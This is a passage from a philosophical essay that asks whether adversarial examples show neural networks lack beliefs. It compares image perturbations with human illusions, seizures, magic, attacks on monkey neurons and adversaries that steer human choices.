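| Panda labelled "gibbon" | Below 1 | Below 1.5 |
| Paired images, smallest change | At most 2 | At most 3 |
| Paired images, largest change | At most 16 | At most 24 |
| Gaziv and colleagues, main result | About 20 | 30 |
| Elsayed and colleagues, brief viewing | At most 32 | At most 49 |
| Typical difference between two photographs | About 85 | 130 |

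In Veerabadran and colleagues' experiment with paired images, the smallest perturbations moved people's choices from 50 to 52 per cent. Those perturbations were at most a tenth as large as the ones from adversarially trained networks that changed 90 per cent of answers. Nobody has shown that changes as small as those in the panda picture can make people misname an animal.

Perturbation size alone does not explain the results, however. The perturbations in the 2018 experiment could be larger than these, yet most people with time to look still recognised the animals. The clearest comparison is within Gaziv and colleagues' study, where perturbations of the same total size had a large effect or almost none, depending on how the network used to guide them had been trained.

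An average of 20 levels can also be misleading, because a cap on total change allows an attacker to change some parts of the picture much more than others. If the attacker changes only a tenth of the values, a total change of 30 is enough to move each of them by about 62 levels, which could be enough to redraw an animal's face.

### Was the person fooled, or did the picture change?

Suppose a perturbed photograph of a cat has a dog's muzzle and drooping ears, and a participant presses "dog". She may be correctly reporting what the picture shows. If so, the researchers haven't fooled her, because they have turned a picture of a cat into a rather odd picture of a dog.

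Elsayed and colleagues anticipated this objection. They counted an answer as a mistake if it differed from the original photograph's label, and assumed that their perturbations were too small to change what the picture showed. They based this assumption on the judgement of a viewer with no time limit. If such a viewer still sees a cat, the picture still shows a cat, and a hurried viewer who says "dog" is wrong.

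This works for brief glimpses but fails for anyone who has time to look. If a perturbation changed an unhurried viewer's answer, the criterion would imply that the picture had changed, so no perturbation could fool that viewer. Elsayed and colleagues recognised the problem and wrote that future work on viewers without a time limit would need something better than human labels to establish an image's true class. They also noted that this class is hard to define for a perturbed image, which is probably no longer a photograph of any real scene.

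Gaziv and colleagues' images would probably fail the test, because looking at them for up to 800 milliseconds did little to restore the original answer. The small effects of 2018 would then count as fooling people, while the much larger effects of 2023 would count as changes to the picture.

There is good evidence that small perturbations can change what a picture shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in one photograph with a pineapple and the hermit crab in another with a strawberry, with total changes of only 19 and 22. Someone who calls the first altered picture a pineapple is right, but random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch perfectly visible. Gaziv and colleagues focused on changes up to 30 because they estimated that people's answers are stable under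 random changes of that size. That is a reasonable way to choose a limit, but it does not guarantee that a computed change of that size will leave the picture's subject intact.

A better measure of the size of a change would not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a measure that always places pictures of the same thing closer together than pictures of different things is as hard as solving the recognition task. We would need to know what each picture shows before we could say whether a change was small enough to leave its subject the same.

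Their experiment with handwritten digits shows that a network can be wrong to keep its original answer after an image is changed. One of the researchers edited digits by hand until they looked like other digits, changing no pixel by more than 40 per cent of the full brightness range. Forty people then judged edited and unedited digits. For 88 per cent of the hand-edited digits, at least 70 per cent of the judges agreed on a new digit. One network was mathematically guaranteed to give the original label for 87 per cent of its test digits under any change up to this size. It agreed with people on only 12 per cent of the hand-edited digits, because it kept giving the original labels when people saw different digits.

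The same thing happens with computed perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* classed 727 of its 2,629 attacked pictures as invalid, meaning that the original labels no longer fitted. A picture counted as valid if at least two of four judges (three people and the language model GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one of the people gave it with high confidence. On 39 per cent of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network. The rest did not clearly show anything. One caption presents such images as evidence of "brittleness in human visual perception", which implies that people misjudged them, but the analysis removes them from the test on the ground that the pictures have changed and their labels are now wrong.

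In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) attacked a robust classifier with a maximum change of 8 levels and showed two of the resulting pictures to a lecture audience, with a short list of labels. Most of the audience agreed with the classifier that a house was a road and that the sea was a mountain. Fort suggests that attacks like these may have altered the features that people and networks both use, and that researchers should not automatically count them as failures. Two pictures and a short list of labels are weak evidence, but the suggestion fits the results for the 2,629 attacked pictures.

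A defender of the parity argument could reply that the original photograph was of a cat, and no later editing can change that. If the question is which animal was photographed, "dog" is false. But Gaziv and colleagues asked people which label most accurately described the image. Even if we treat the answer as a false belief about the original animal, it is as intelligible as the stage visitor's belief in the painted door, because anyone who looks at the picture can see why a participant would say "dog".

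Perturbations from adversarially trained networks have a stronger effect on people's answers, but they work by giving people visible reasons to answer differently, which makes the answers easier to understand. This is a serious problem for the parity argument, which needs unintelligible human behaviour, and it remains a problem whether or not we say that the people were fooled.

But critics of machine belief must then treat networks the same way. If the picture now has enough dog features to justify a person's answer, it also justifies the same answer from an adversarially trained network. The critics can't use such pictures to show that networks behave unintelligibly, and have to rely on others, such as the panda. Their premise then seems to apply only to networks with a certain kind of training.

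Some perturbations fall between these cases. They are large enough to change the network's answer but not most people's. This range is wide, since a perturbation typically has to be about twice as large to change a person's answer. Within it, the network's answer may depend on features that a person could see but would give less weight. That looks more like poor judgement than the gibbon answer does, although nobody appears to have asked people whether they find such answers reasonable.

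### Images that divide viewers

Disagreement between people could provide the better standard that Elsayed and colleagues wanted. If one person called a picture a dog while everyone else, with plenty of time to look, still saw a cat, we would have grounds for saying that she was wrong and that it was still a picture of a cat. This test would require images designed for a particular viewer.

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce handwritten digits near the boundary between two labels. For some images, one network gave roughly equal probabilities to two digits, such as 3 and 7. For others, one network classified the image as a 3 and another classified it as a 7. After excluding many participants who failed attention checks, the researchers had 116,715 answers from 246 people to 19,943 images. For almost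 80 per cent of the images, at least four in five answers were one of the two intended digits.

A network tuned to one participant's answers predicted that person's answers about 5 percentage points better than a network tuned to the whole group. Tuning to individuals improved the predictions for 241 of the 246 participants.

In a second experiment, 18 people each judged about 500 digits in a laboratory. The researchers tuned a network to each person and used pairs of these networks to create new images, intended to make one person answer "3", for instance, and the other "7". The share of trials on which the two people gave the two intended digits, regardless of who gave which, was about 3 percentage points higher than with the earlier images. Among those trials, the share in which each person gave the digit intended for them rose by about 12 points.

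These gains are small, but they came from a few hundred button presses per person and no information about anyone's brain. They suggest that people's perceptual boundaries differ in ways a network can partly learn. They do not provide the missing standard of truth, because the images were ambiguous by design. If a shape is halfway between a 3 and a 7, neither answer is wrong. A stronger test would start with a digit that everyone reads as a 3 and alter it so that only one person reads it as a 7.

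### Robust networks that disagree with people

Reznik and colleagues tested whether adversarially trained networks see much as people do, as their success as guides might suggest. They used the pictures described earlier, to which two robust networks give opposite labels. To make these pictures, a search program varied the numbers that an image generator turns into a natural-looking picture, scored each result by how confidently each network gave its assigned label, and focused the next round on the best candidates. The pictures did not have to stay close to an existing photograph.

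The four networks matched people's choices only about half the time. The mismatch is clearest on the pictures for which all ten viewers chose the same label. On each of these, one of the two networks preferred a different label. The viewers' confidence ratings also show that they were not always just picking the less bad option. When a viewer was certain, the majority of the others gave the same answer about 93 per cent of the time, while the networks' agreement with the viewer stayed near 50 per cent.

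Some of the pictures were strange or hard to describe, so not every disagreement is an obvious mistake by a network. But where ten people confidently agree on what they see, there is no more visible support for the network's label than there was for "gibbon". Adversarial training makes many of a network's errors intelligible, but others remain as puzzling as before.

This does not conflict with Gaziv and colleagues' results. To steer people towards "dog", a network must share some of the features they use to recognise dogs, but it need not draw the line between dogs and other things where they do. Reznik and colleagues searched for the places where the lines differ. Adversarial training requires a network's label to stay the same only within a small distance of each training photograph, and does not directly constrain its labels for pictures further away. Among the 17 other robust networks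 Reznik and colleagues tested, those that best resisted attacks did not agree with people noticeably more often than the rest.

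## Visual illusions and other exploits of human perception

Researchers used networks to make nearly all the images described so far, but people found ways to mislead human perception long before that. Some of these older methods affect judgement far more reliably than any small perturbation does, so a defender of the parity argument might cite them as proof that people share the networks' vulnerability. But the argument's first premise requires behaviour that no reasonable beliefs and desires would explain, and the misled person may only have formed a false belief or made a slip.

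### Lines that look unequal

In 1889 the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer drew two lines of equal length, each with a pair of short fins at both ends. The line whose fins spread outwards looks longer than the line whose fins fold back over it. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) describes an experiment in which the line that looks shorter had to be about 28 per cent longer than the other before people judged them equal. When blindfolded people felt raised ridges in the same arrangement, the difference was 30 per cent.

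Someone who sees the figure for the first time and says that one line is longer has an ordinary false belief. It fits what she sees, and it predicts what else she will do. For example, she would choose that line if the two were pieces of string and she needed the longer one.

Someone who has measured the two lines in a visual illusion may believe they are equal, though one still looks longer to her. If we ask how they look, she says "unequal". If we offer her ten pounds for the answer a ruler would confirm, she says "equal". We can predict both answers by assuming that she believes the lines are equal and that they look unequal to her. So the illusion is no problem for the intentional stance, as long as we don't mistake how the lines look to her for what she believes.

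Fodor thought that such illusions persist because vision is a module, a subsystem with access to only limited information. The viewer's knowledge of the measurement never reaches the process that makes the lines look unequal. *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?*, a 1999 paper by the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, defends a more detailed version of this idea. He calls a process cognitively penetrable if what a person learns can change its result in a way that makes sense given what she has learned. Solving a crossword is penetrable, because someone who learns that a word begins with B will drop the answers that don't. Pylyshyn argues that beliefs can affect seeing at only two points, by directing attention beforehand and by helping the viewer recognise things afterwards. Between these points is what he calls early vision, which works out the shapes and surfaces in a scene without being influenced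 by beliefs.

McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion*, objected to Fodor's use of the figure. They relied on a 1960s study of 16 societies in which some groups, such as the San of southern Africa, seemed barely to see the illusion, which would mean that experience shapes early vision. Amir and Firestone reply that the cross-cultural results are inconsistent, and that even guppies raised among gravel and plants behave as if they see the illusion. The dispute matters little here, because even if a whole childhood of experience can change how the lines look, measuring them would not make them look equal. A viewer who measured them would believe they were equal while still seeing them as unequal, and this difference lets an observer distinguish what she sees from what she believes.

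### Shadows, syllables and a missing ball

In 1995 the vision scientist Edward Adelson published a picture of a chequered board with a shadow across it. A light square in the shadow and a dark square outside it are exactly the same grey, but the light square looks much lighter. Adelson's Perceptual Science Group at MIT explains that the visual system has to work out the colour of surfaces, even though a white surface in shadow may reflect less light than a black one in full light. It therefore compares each square with its neighbours and discounts gradual changes in brightness, which usually come from shadows.

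The group considers the effect a success of the visual system. A viewer who calls one square light and the other dark correctly describes the board in the picture and is mistaken only about the shade of the ink. *Adelson's Checker-shadow illusion*, an online demonstration, similarly argues that people asked which square is brighter sensibly judge the material.

The McGurk effect looks more like the panda error because it changes which category a person reports. When a recorded voice says "ba" while a video shows lips saying "ga", many people hear "da". According to *Visual Influences on Auditory Behavioral, Neural, and Perceptual Processes*, 98 per cent of adults did so in the original experiment, and the effect persisted even though they knew about the mismatch. Later results vary more. Across nine recordings, the twins in *A Laboratory Study of the McGurk Effect* reported a fused syllable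 48 per cent of the time on average. Brown, Hedayati and colleagues (2018) note in *What accounts for individual differences in susceptibility to the McGurk effect?* that individual rates range from 0 to 100 per cent in some studies.

"Da" is a reasonable answer given this evidence. The speaker's lips never close, which they would have to do for "ba", and the sound does not fit "ga" well. A listener who closes her eyes can hear the "ba" and work out what happened. Knowledge may also influence speech perception more than it influences early vision as Pylyshyn describes it. *The unity hypothesis revisited* discusses early evidence that the effect may weaken when listeners know the speaker and can tell the voice belongs to someone else.

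Stage magic is closer to a targeted attack, because the magician wants the audience to reach a particular false conclusion. In the vanishing ball trick, the magician throws a ball up and catches it a few times, then only pretends to throw it while looking upwards. *The Phantom Vanish Magic Trick* cites a study in which 63 per cent of adults reported seeing a ball that the magician never threw. Later studies found that the trick can work without the upward look, and even without the earlier real throws.

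*A psychologically-based taxonomy of misdirection* (Kuhn, Caffaratti and colleagues, 2014) classifies magicians' methods by whether they act on perception, memory or reasoning, so misdirection involves more than controlling where people look. *Magic and cognition*, a 2026 review, covers 17 studies of attention and misdirection and describes how spectators can miss a crucial event within their field of view. Magic depends on the intentional stance, because the magician has to predict what the audience will notice, expect and infer. A trick in which a ball disappears exploits spectators' sensible expectations about balls, and without those expectations nobody would be astonished.

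### Eggs too big to sit on

The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that some animals prefer exaggerated models to the real thing. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a red spot on the parent's bill, but they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. An oystercatcher may ignore its own egg and try to sit on an artificial one far too large for it.

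Tinbergen varied features of his models, such as colour and shape, and recorded which versions got the strongest response. An attacker who could see a network's answers but not its weights might work in much the same way. The results also resemble the fooling images that a network classifies as a bagel, because both present a feature that normally indicates the right object but leave out the rest of the object.

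It is harder to say what the oystercatcher believes. If it takes the model for an egg and prefers larger eggs, that would explain its choice, but not why it keeps trying to sit on something it plainly cannot cover. The design stance explains that better, as a fixed response to size. We can accept this explanation and still say that the bird knows where its nest is. The example gives the parity argument some support, at least among people who think that birds have beliefs. However, they may hold, as Dennett does about the duckling, that such inflexible behaviour is a reason to be cautious about ascribing beliefs.

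### When an image causes a seizure

On 16 December 1997, Japanese television showed an episode of the cartoon Pokémon in which red and blue frames alternated about 12 times a second for several seconds. Harding and Harding (2007) report in *Photosensitive Epilepsy and Image Safety* that 685 people were admitted to hospital and that 560 of them had definitely had seizures, 76 per cent of those 560 for the first time. Fisher, Harding and colleagues (2005), in *Photic and pattern induced seizures*, say only that 685 children visited a hospital. An estimated 7 million children were watching, so very roughly one viewer in 12,500 had a definite seizure.

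Suppose one of these viewers was a boy who had sat down because he liked the programme and had just asked for a biscuit. Then he lost consciousness, fell to the floor and began to jerk. We have to turn to physiology to explain this, because nothing he believed or wanted gave him a reason to do it. It was not a slip either, since no habit or lapse of attention overrode his better judgement.

That explanation is still incomplete. Fisher, Acharya and colleagues (2022), in *Visually sensitive seizures*, say that the mechanisms are largely unknown, but they identify two necessary conditions for the abnormal brain response behind these seizures. The image must produce a large response in the brain, and it must synchronise that activity. Stripes that drift in one direction can cause discomfort and a large response, but they don't cause seizures, presumably because the activity is not synchronised.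 Images that do cause seizures are rare in nature. Their energy is concentrated at the flicker rates and stripe widths to which human vision is generally most sensitive, much as an attacker's perturbation is concentrated on whatever a network responds to most.

Some people have used such images as weapons. In 2016 someone sent a flashing image and a threatening message to a *Newsweek* journalist who was known to have epilepsy, and the journalist had a seizure.

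Nobody infers from this that the boy has no beliefs. His liking for the programme still explains why he was on the sofa, and his confusion about what happened will explain the questions he asks when he recovers. The seizure interrupts a pattern that holds before and after it. The case is therefore a good reply to the claim that a system has no beliefs if some input can make its behaviour unintelligible. Because it really happened, proponents of the parity argument need not imagine what an attacker could do with access to a brain.

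But unlike asking for the biscuit, the seizure was not something the boy did. A classifier that labels a panda "gibbon" uses the same process that produces its correct labels. If it has beliefs about pictures at all, we would expect to find them in its labels. A file that crashes the computer would be a closer counterpart to the seizure, and critics of machine belief do not base their argument on crashes. In Dennett's terms, the seizure is a breakdown and the panda error is a weakness in a system that is working as built.

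Sunflower syndrome is a less clear-cut case. People with this rare condition, which Fisher, Acharya and colleagues describe, turn towards the sun and wave their spread fingers in front of their eyes. In 1951, the neurologist Henri Gastaut wrote that they were bringing on their own seizures. But in a later study that recorded both video and brain activity, 89 per cent of the waving episodes began less than a second after the abnormal brain activity did, which suggests that the waving is part of the seizure.

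If so, light can make a person do something organised and apparently purposeful that no belief or desire explains. But some patients say they find the experience pleasant, so they may have a motive. Even if they don't, the waving isn't an answer to a question, and the condition affects very few people. The waving is still closer than a convulsion to the kind of case the parity argument requires.

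### How illusions differ from adversarial examples

People discovered most illusions by hand, often by accident. Evolution has also produced exploits, such as the cuckoo chick that gets a much smaller warbler to feed it. An attacker on a neural network, by contrast, computes the change that will have the most effect. This difference in method may partly explain why the results differ. Trial and error finds effects strong enough to survive a rough drawing and common enough for other people to confirm, but it would almost never find a precise arrangement of 150,000 pixel values that confused a single viewer.

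The known illusions are also few and general. The Müller-Lyer illusion works in any colour, and Amir and Firestone show versions with semicircles, dots or faces instead of fins. An attacker trying to fool a network usually computes a separate perturbation for each photograph, although researchers have found single perturbations that work on most photographs.

The difference between illusions and adversarial examples matters if, as Dennett holds, beliefs and desires are a short description of what a creature does. Illusions add only a short list of exceptions to the description of what people believe, because a rule such as "lines with outward fins look longer" covers countless drawings. For nearly every photograph that an ordinary classifier labels correctly, there is an adversarial copy that it gets wrong, and no short rule that a person could apply by looking predicts which label each copy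 will get.

Most illusions also seem to come from assumptions that are useful in ordinary life. The checker shadow is the clearest example. For the Müller-Lyer figure, the psychologist Richard Gregory proposed in 1963 that outward fins resemble the far corner of a room, so the visual system treats that line as more distant and enlarges it to compensate. In 2005 Howe and Purves tested more broadly whether the illusion reflects the lengths of real objects. They used a laser scanner to measure the distance of every point in a set of outdoor photographs. Where a photograph matched the longer-looking version of the figure, the object in the scene was more likely to be physically longer. This held whether or not the scene contained buildings. On that evidence, trusting the appearance is reasonable in ordinary scenes, though it gives the wrong answer for the drawing.

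A defender of networks can reply that these explanations came long after the illusions. Gregory's proposal appeared 74 years after Müller-Lyer's drawing, and it has many rivals, including theories based on eye movements, on blur and on averaging the line with its fins. Amir and Firestone say the field still has no complete account. Even the checker shadow is less settled than it may seem, since the Illusions Index's *Adelson's Checker-Shadow Illusion* explains that contrast between neighbouring regions cannot account for the whole effect. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples only in 2013, and within six years Ilyas and colleagues had evidence that many of them contain features that predict the label. It would be premature to say that the network's errors have no comparable explanation.

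This is a fair reply to the claim that illusions have good explanations and adversarial examples do not. But people in 1889 could understand why a viewer said that one line was longer just by looking at the drawing, without a theory. Human errors make sense to us partly because we have the same eyes, and an observer with a ruler but no human vision might find the viewer's answer as strange as "gibbon". That helps the defender, since a network's answer may likewise seem strange partly because we can't see what the network detects. Even so, the observer could learn the rule about fins from a few examples and then predict what people would say about new drawings, while nobody has found such a rule for the panda.

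### Finding out that one was misled

People can discover that an illusion has misled them and correct for it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whom Amir and Firestone quote, says that a person who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines must learn to distrust her impression of any line with fins. She will still see the lines as unequal, but she will no longer believe that they are. To correct for the illusion, she has to recognise the figure, remember the measurement and give it more weight than what she sees.

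An ordinary image classifier can't measure a picture or remember earlier ones. Unless someone retrains it, it will give the altered panda the same label the thousandth time it receives it. Critics of machine belief could reasonably give this more weight than the error itself, because we normally expect a believer to be able to change its mind when it gets new evidence.

People can correct a visual illusion by reflection only if they have outside information. Nobody can tell that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal in length just by thinking about them. The viewer has to measure them or be told by someone who has, and a classifier can do neither.

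A photosensitive viewer can know exactly what a flashing image will do and still have a seizure. Reflection therefore offers no protection, and such images have to be kept away from people. In *Visually-provoked seizures*, Fisher, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) advise designers to avoid bright patterns that flash 10 to 20 times a second. *Red-light flashing pens and seizures in children* reports that after the Pokémon broadcast, rules spread internationally limiting flashes to three a second when they cover more than a quarter of the screen, and that seizures attributed to television became less common in Japan.

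### Illusions in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, are better able than classifiers to correct themselves, because someone can tell them the facts, rephrase the question or let them reason before they answer. Researchers have therefore begun to test them on the classic illusions. The main difficulty is that their training data includes the famous figures and their explanations, so a model may give the right answer, or the typical human one, without relying on the picture.

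The first results suggested that models were relying a good deal on recall. In *IllusionBench+* (2025), the best model, GPT-4o, answered 81 per cent of true-or-false questions correctly but still did worse than people. It did well on classic illusions and less well on trap images, which resemble a classic illusion without being one.

In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) altered 27 illusions so that the right answer changed, for instance by making two equal circles clearly unequal. They asked each question in opposite forms ("Are they the same?" and "Are they different?") and gave credit only if both answers were right. GPT-5 scored 92 per cent on the original illusions and 4 per cent on the altered ones. People easily see the changes, so many of GPT-5's answers must have come from memory.

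Memory was only part of the problem. When Sun and colleagues removed the parts of the figures that create the illusion, the same kind of alteration still lowered GPT-5's score from 97 to 52 per cent, so the model often missed the difference even without a famous figure to mislead it. Other models failed for other reasons. The smaller Qwen models, for example, seemed to have trouble seeing the figures.

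Newer models do much better at separating what is there from how it looks. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 300 new drawings based on 25 illusions. Some drawings reversed the parts that create the illusion, and others left them out. Watanabe asked about each drawing in eight ways. In one, he asked which line is actually longer. In another, he told the model that the lines were equal and asked which looked longer. The table gives the share of answers that matched the illusion.

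| Model | Asked for the physical fact | Told the truth, then asked how it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, without thinking | 13% | 71% |
| Haiku 5.5, with thinking | 3% | 81% |
| Sonnet 5.5, without thinking | 0.4% | 89% |
| Sonnet 5.5, with thinking | 0.6% | 87% |

The figures in the last column may be too high, because the words "even so" encourage the model to pick a side. Watanabe therefore checked which side the models picked. After hearing the truth, Sonnet with thinking picked the side the illusion favours in 85 per cent of the answers that named one, and its choice switched when the drawing was reversed. For the Müller-Lyer and checker-shadow figures, it picked that side essentially every time. Haiku without thinking did little better than chance on this measure.

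These answers resemble those of the viewer with the ruler, who says that the lines are equal but look unequal. We can predict both answers just as easily with the intentional stance, by ascribing to Sonnet the belief that the lines are equal and knowledge of how the figure looks to people.

But we can't tell from this whether anything looks unequal to the model. Watanabe acknowledges that the models may have learned how people describe such figures, and some of the results support this. In the Kanizsa figure, notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't there. When Watanabe turned the notches outwards, so that people no longer see the triangle, the models still reported one at least 90 per cent of the time. Other results are harder to attribute to memory, such as the switch of sides in the reversed drawings. Sonnet also showed no sign of the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines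 make one of two equal bars look longer, although that figure is nearly as famous as Müller-Lyer's.

Watanabe did not test people on the drawings, and both models come from the same company. A more decisive test would use an illusion that nobody had described before the model was trained. If the model reported the illusion, it could not have learned the answer from people.

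## What an attacker with full access to a human brain could do

Nobody has searched a human brain for weaknesses the way an attacker searches a network. According to the third premise of the parity argument, this is why we know of more and stranger failures in networks than in people. If that is the whole explanation, people only seem harder to fool, and an attacker with full access to a brain would find human counterparts to the panda.

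White-box access to a person would mean knowing how her neurons connect, how strong each connection is and what state each neuron is in when the picture appears. The attacker could then calculate how each pixel affects her answer. Experimenters don't have this access, so they use a substitute, usually an artificial neural network that resembles human vision to some degree. Any effect they achieve is therefore a lower bound on what full access would allow, since an attacker with full access could use the same image and might find a better one.

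But a lower bound doesn't show how much higher the true figure is. If a burglar with a bent wire can open 2 locks in 100, a locksmith with the drawings can open at least 2, but might open 3 or all 100. Researchers could learn more by improving the stand-in and measuring how much the effect grows.

### Attacks on monkey neurons

The best stand-ins so far are experiments on macaques, whose vision is much like ours and whose neurons researchers can record with implanted electrodes. Most of these experiments study the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects.

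In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), Yuan, Xiao and colleagues tried to make human faces pass for monkey faces. They added a layer to an ordinary network to predict the responses of 22 face-selective neurons in one monkey. The model explained about 40 per cent of the variation in the neurons' responses to new pictures. They then altered human faces until the model predicted the pattern of activity that monkey faces produce. For comparison, they attacked 14 ordinary networks at once, much as the 2018 experiment on brief viewing had done.

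When they showed the pictures to two monkeys, the neurons responded to 19 per cent of the altered human faces as if they were monkey faces, at the largest change tested. People were misled more often, calling 64 per cent of the faces monkeys when they had at least a second to look. Blurring, scrambling and other untargeted damage of the same size produced that answer at most 14 per cent of the time, and images altered to fool ordinary networks barely affected either the neurons or the people. So even a rough model of the target, fitted to another species, made the attack much more effective.

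However, the changes were large, averaging about 28 brightness levels, compared with the roughly 20 that were enough to steer people among nine animals. As in that experiment, most people may call an altered face a monkey's simply because it now looks like one. When Yuan and colleagues turned monkey faces or visual noise into human faces, the best method was to blend in a picture of the target, which worked on people up to 77 and 94 per cent of the time, respectively. Seeing a face in the noise was not a strange mistake, because the experimenters had put one there.

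Yuan and colleagues also report that the threshold at which networks changed their answers was over 100 times lower than for people, but that ratio compares squared changes. Measured in brightness levels, half of the altered human faces fooled the networks at an average change of about 1.4, compared with 27 for people, a ratio of about 19. For monkey faces the ratio was about 11. The researchers think their figure of over 100 is probably an overestimate, because they could optimise images against networks much more easily than against people.

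Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, made far smaller changes and measured individual recording sites, each of which picks up a few neighbouring neurons. They defined a site's sensitivity as:

largest change in the site's response to any perturbation of total size ε ÷ standard deviation of its responses to ordinary pictures

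For example, if a site's firing normally varies by 40 spikes a second from picture to picture and a perturbation shifts it by 60, its sensitivity is 1.5.

Nobody can try every perturbation on a living monkey, so Guo and colleagues used a model to choose which ones to try. Each day they computed perturbations on the model, showed the perturbed pictures to the monkey, and refitted the model to the responses. For the smallest perturbations, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. This is direct evidence that tests with poor access underestimate sensitivity, at least in single neurons.

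By the last day, the 21 sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The researchers had white-box access to the networks but only a model of the neurons, so the comparison favoured the monkey. Guo and colleagues call their sensitivity figure for the neurons "strictly a lower bound", so better attacks on the neurons could only widen the gap with the trained networks.

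The smallest perturbations had a total change of 1, which averages about two-thirds of a brightness level and is comparable to the change in the panda picture. When 50 people saw pairs of pictures for a tenth of a second each and judged whether they were identical, they detected perturbations of this size 51 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A total change of about 4 was enough, on average, to make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as it normally did to its most preferred. At a total change of 10, the sites fired at 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for their most preferred categories, though the pictures usually didn't look like anything in those categories.

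This resembles the panda error more closely than anything researchers have found in human answers. A small change to a picture of a dog, say, makes the neuron respond as if the picture showed something else, and people looking at it can't see why. But interpretationism concerns the behaviour of the whole creature, not of a single neuron. Guo and colleagues offer two explanations of why perception seems sturdy when its components are not. It may not be sturdy, and nobody has attacked it properly. Or the brain may correct such errors by combining the responses of many neurons or at a later stage.

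An attack on one site is weak evidence about which explanation is right, because a perturbation tuned to that site may not affect the others. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) attacked groups of about ten sites at once. They recorded responses to thousands of photographs on one day, fitted a model overnight, and showed perturbed pictures the next day. They aimed to raise the activity of chosen sites without disturbing the rest.

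Across four experiments in three monkeys, the perturbed images typically shifted a site's activity by 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction. A site's normal range spans about four standard deviations. The intended shift was 2.6 times as large as the unintended shift, or 4.9 times when the researchers averaged over several images. One site fired at 54 to 294 spikes a second for the original images and averaged 514 for the perturbed ones. The method also worked when the monkeys saw a sequence of views like those the eye takes in as it moves around a scene.

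The attack still fell short of the model's prediction, and a simulation suggests how much full access might add. Gaziv and colleagues replaced the monkey with units from their own model, then tried to recover those units from data, as an experimenter would. Even with as many pictures as ImageNet contains, the attack was only about a fifth as precise as predicted. If small errors in a stand-in model reduce precision that much, existing experiments may greatly understate what an attacker with a perfect model could do to neurons.

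The experiments did not test what the monkeys saw. The perturbed pictures look almost unchanged to people. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many different states of the inferior temporal cortex may go with the same perception. In that case, an attacker could push the neurons far outside their usual range and the animal would still see a dog, which would count against the access premise. Alternatively, the attack may not have changed what the monkeys saw because it controlled only ten sites in a region with about 10 million neurons. That explanation would leave the premise open.

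### An adversary trained on human choices

Attackers can also work with a model of what people do, and ignore their neurons. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this for simple decisions. Their method had three steps:

1. They recorded people doing a task under normal conditions and trained a network to predict each person's next choice from the earlier ones.
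2. They trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the first. It learned by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of simulated steps, which would have been impractical with people.
3. They let the adversary control the task for new participants.

In the first task, people chose between two squares 100 times and learned after each choice whether they had won a cent. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) had introduced the task in a competition to bias people's choices. The adversary decided which squares would pay on each trial and tried to make people prefer one of them, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. In the second task, people pressed a key when they saw a common shape and did not press it when they saw a rare one, and the adversary chose when the rare shape appeared. The third task was an investment game of ten rounds.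 In each round, the participant received 20 units and could hand over any part of them. The experimenter tripled the amount handed over, and the adversary decided how much of the tripled amount to give back.

| Task | People whose data trained the model | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Chose the target 70% of the time (no preference: 50%) |
| Press or hold back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors in 350 trials (random order: 9.5) |
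| Investment, selfish adversary | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned more than by repaying at random |
| Investment, fair adversary | 232 | 155 | Players' earnings were closer than with random repayment |

The first task also tests how much access matters. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to exploit a standard learning algorithm instead of people. This adversary obtained the target choice 58 per cent of the time against the network that imitated people, while the adversary trained on that network obtained it 76 per cent of the time. An attack designed for one learner therefore lost most of its effect against another, as perturbations computed on one network often do.

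A shift from 50 to 70 per cent is far larger than the shift from 50 to 52 that the smallest image perturbations produced, but the participants' choices are easy to understand given what they saw. The adversary rewarded the target square early on, until participants had settled on it. It then assigned rewards to the other square on trials when participants were unlikely to choose it, so they mostly didn't see those rewards.

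Suppose a participant chooses the left square 70 times and finds 20 of its 25 rewards. She chooses the right square 30 times and finds only 4. She has won on 29 per cent of her left choices and 13 per cent of her right ones, so she can reasonably believe that the left square pays better. The belief is false because the adversary arranged her evidence, but anyone who saw the same results and wanted the money would make much the same choices.

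Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, obtained almost the same result without a trained adversary. They entered a hand-written algorithm in the competition, under the same rule of 25 rewards for each option. It placed rewards on the target at regular, slowly lengthening intervals, and broke off the pattern whenever the participant tried the other option. People chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time. The algorithm was based on a simple psychological hypothesis, that people like to find a pattern and check that it continues. It could hardly have worked so well if people's choices made no sense.

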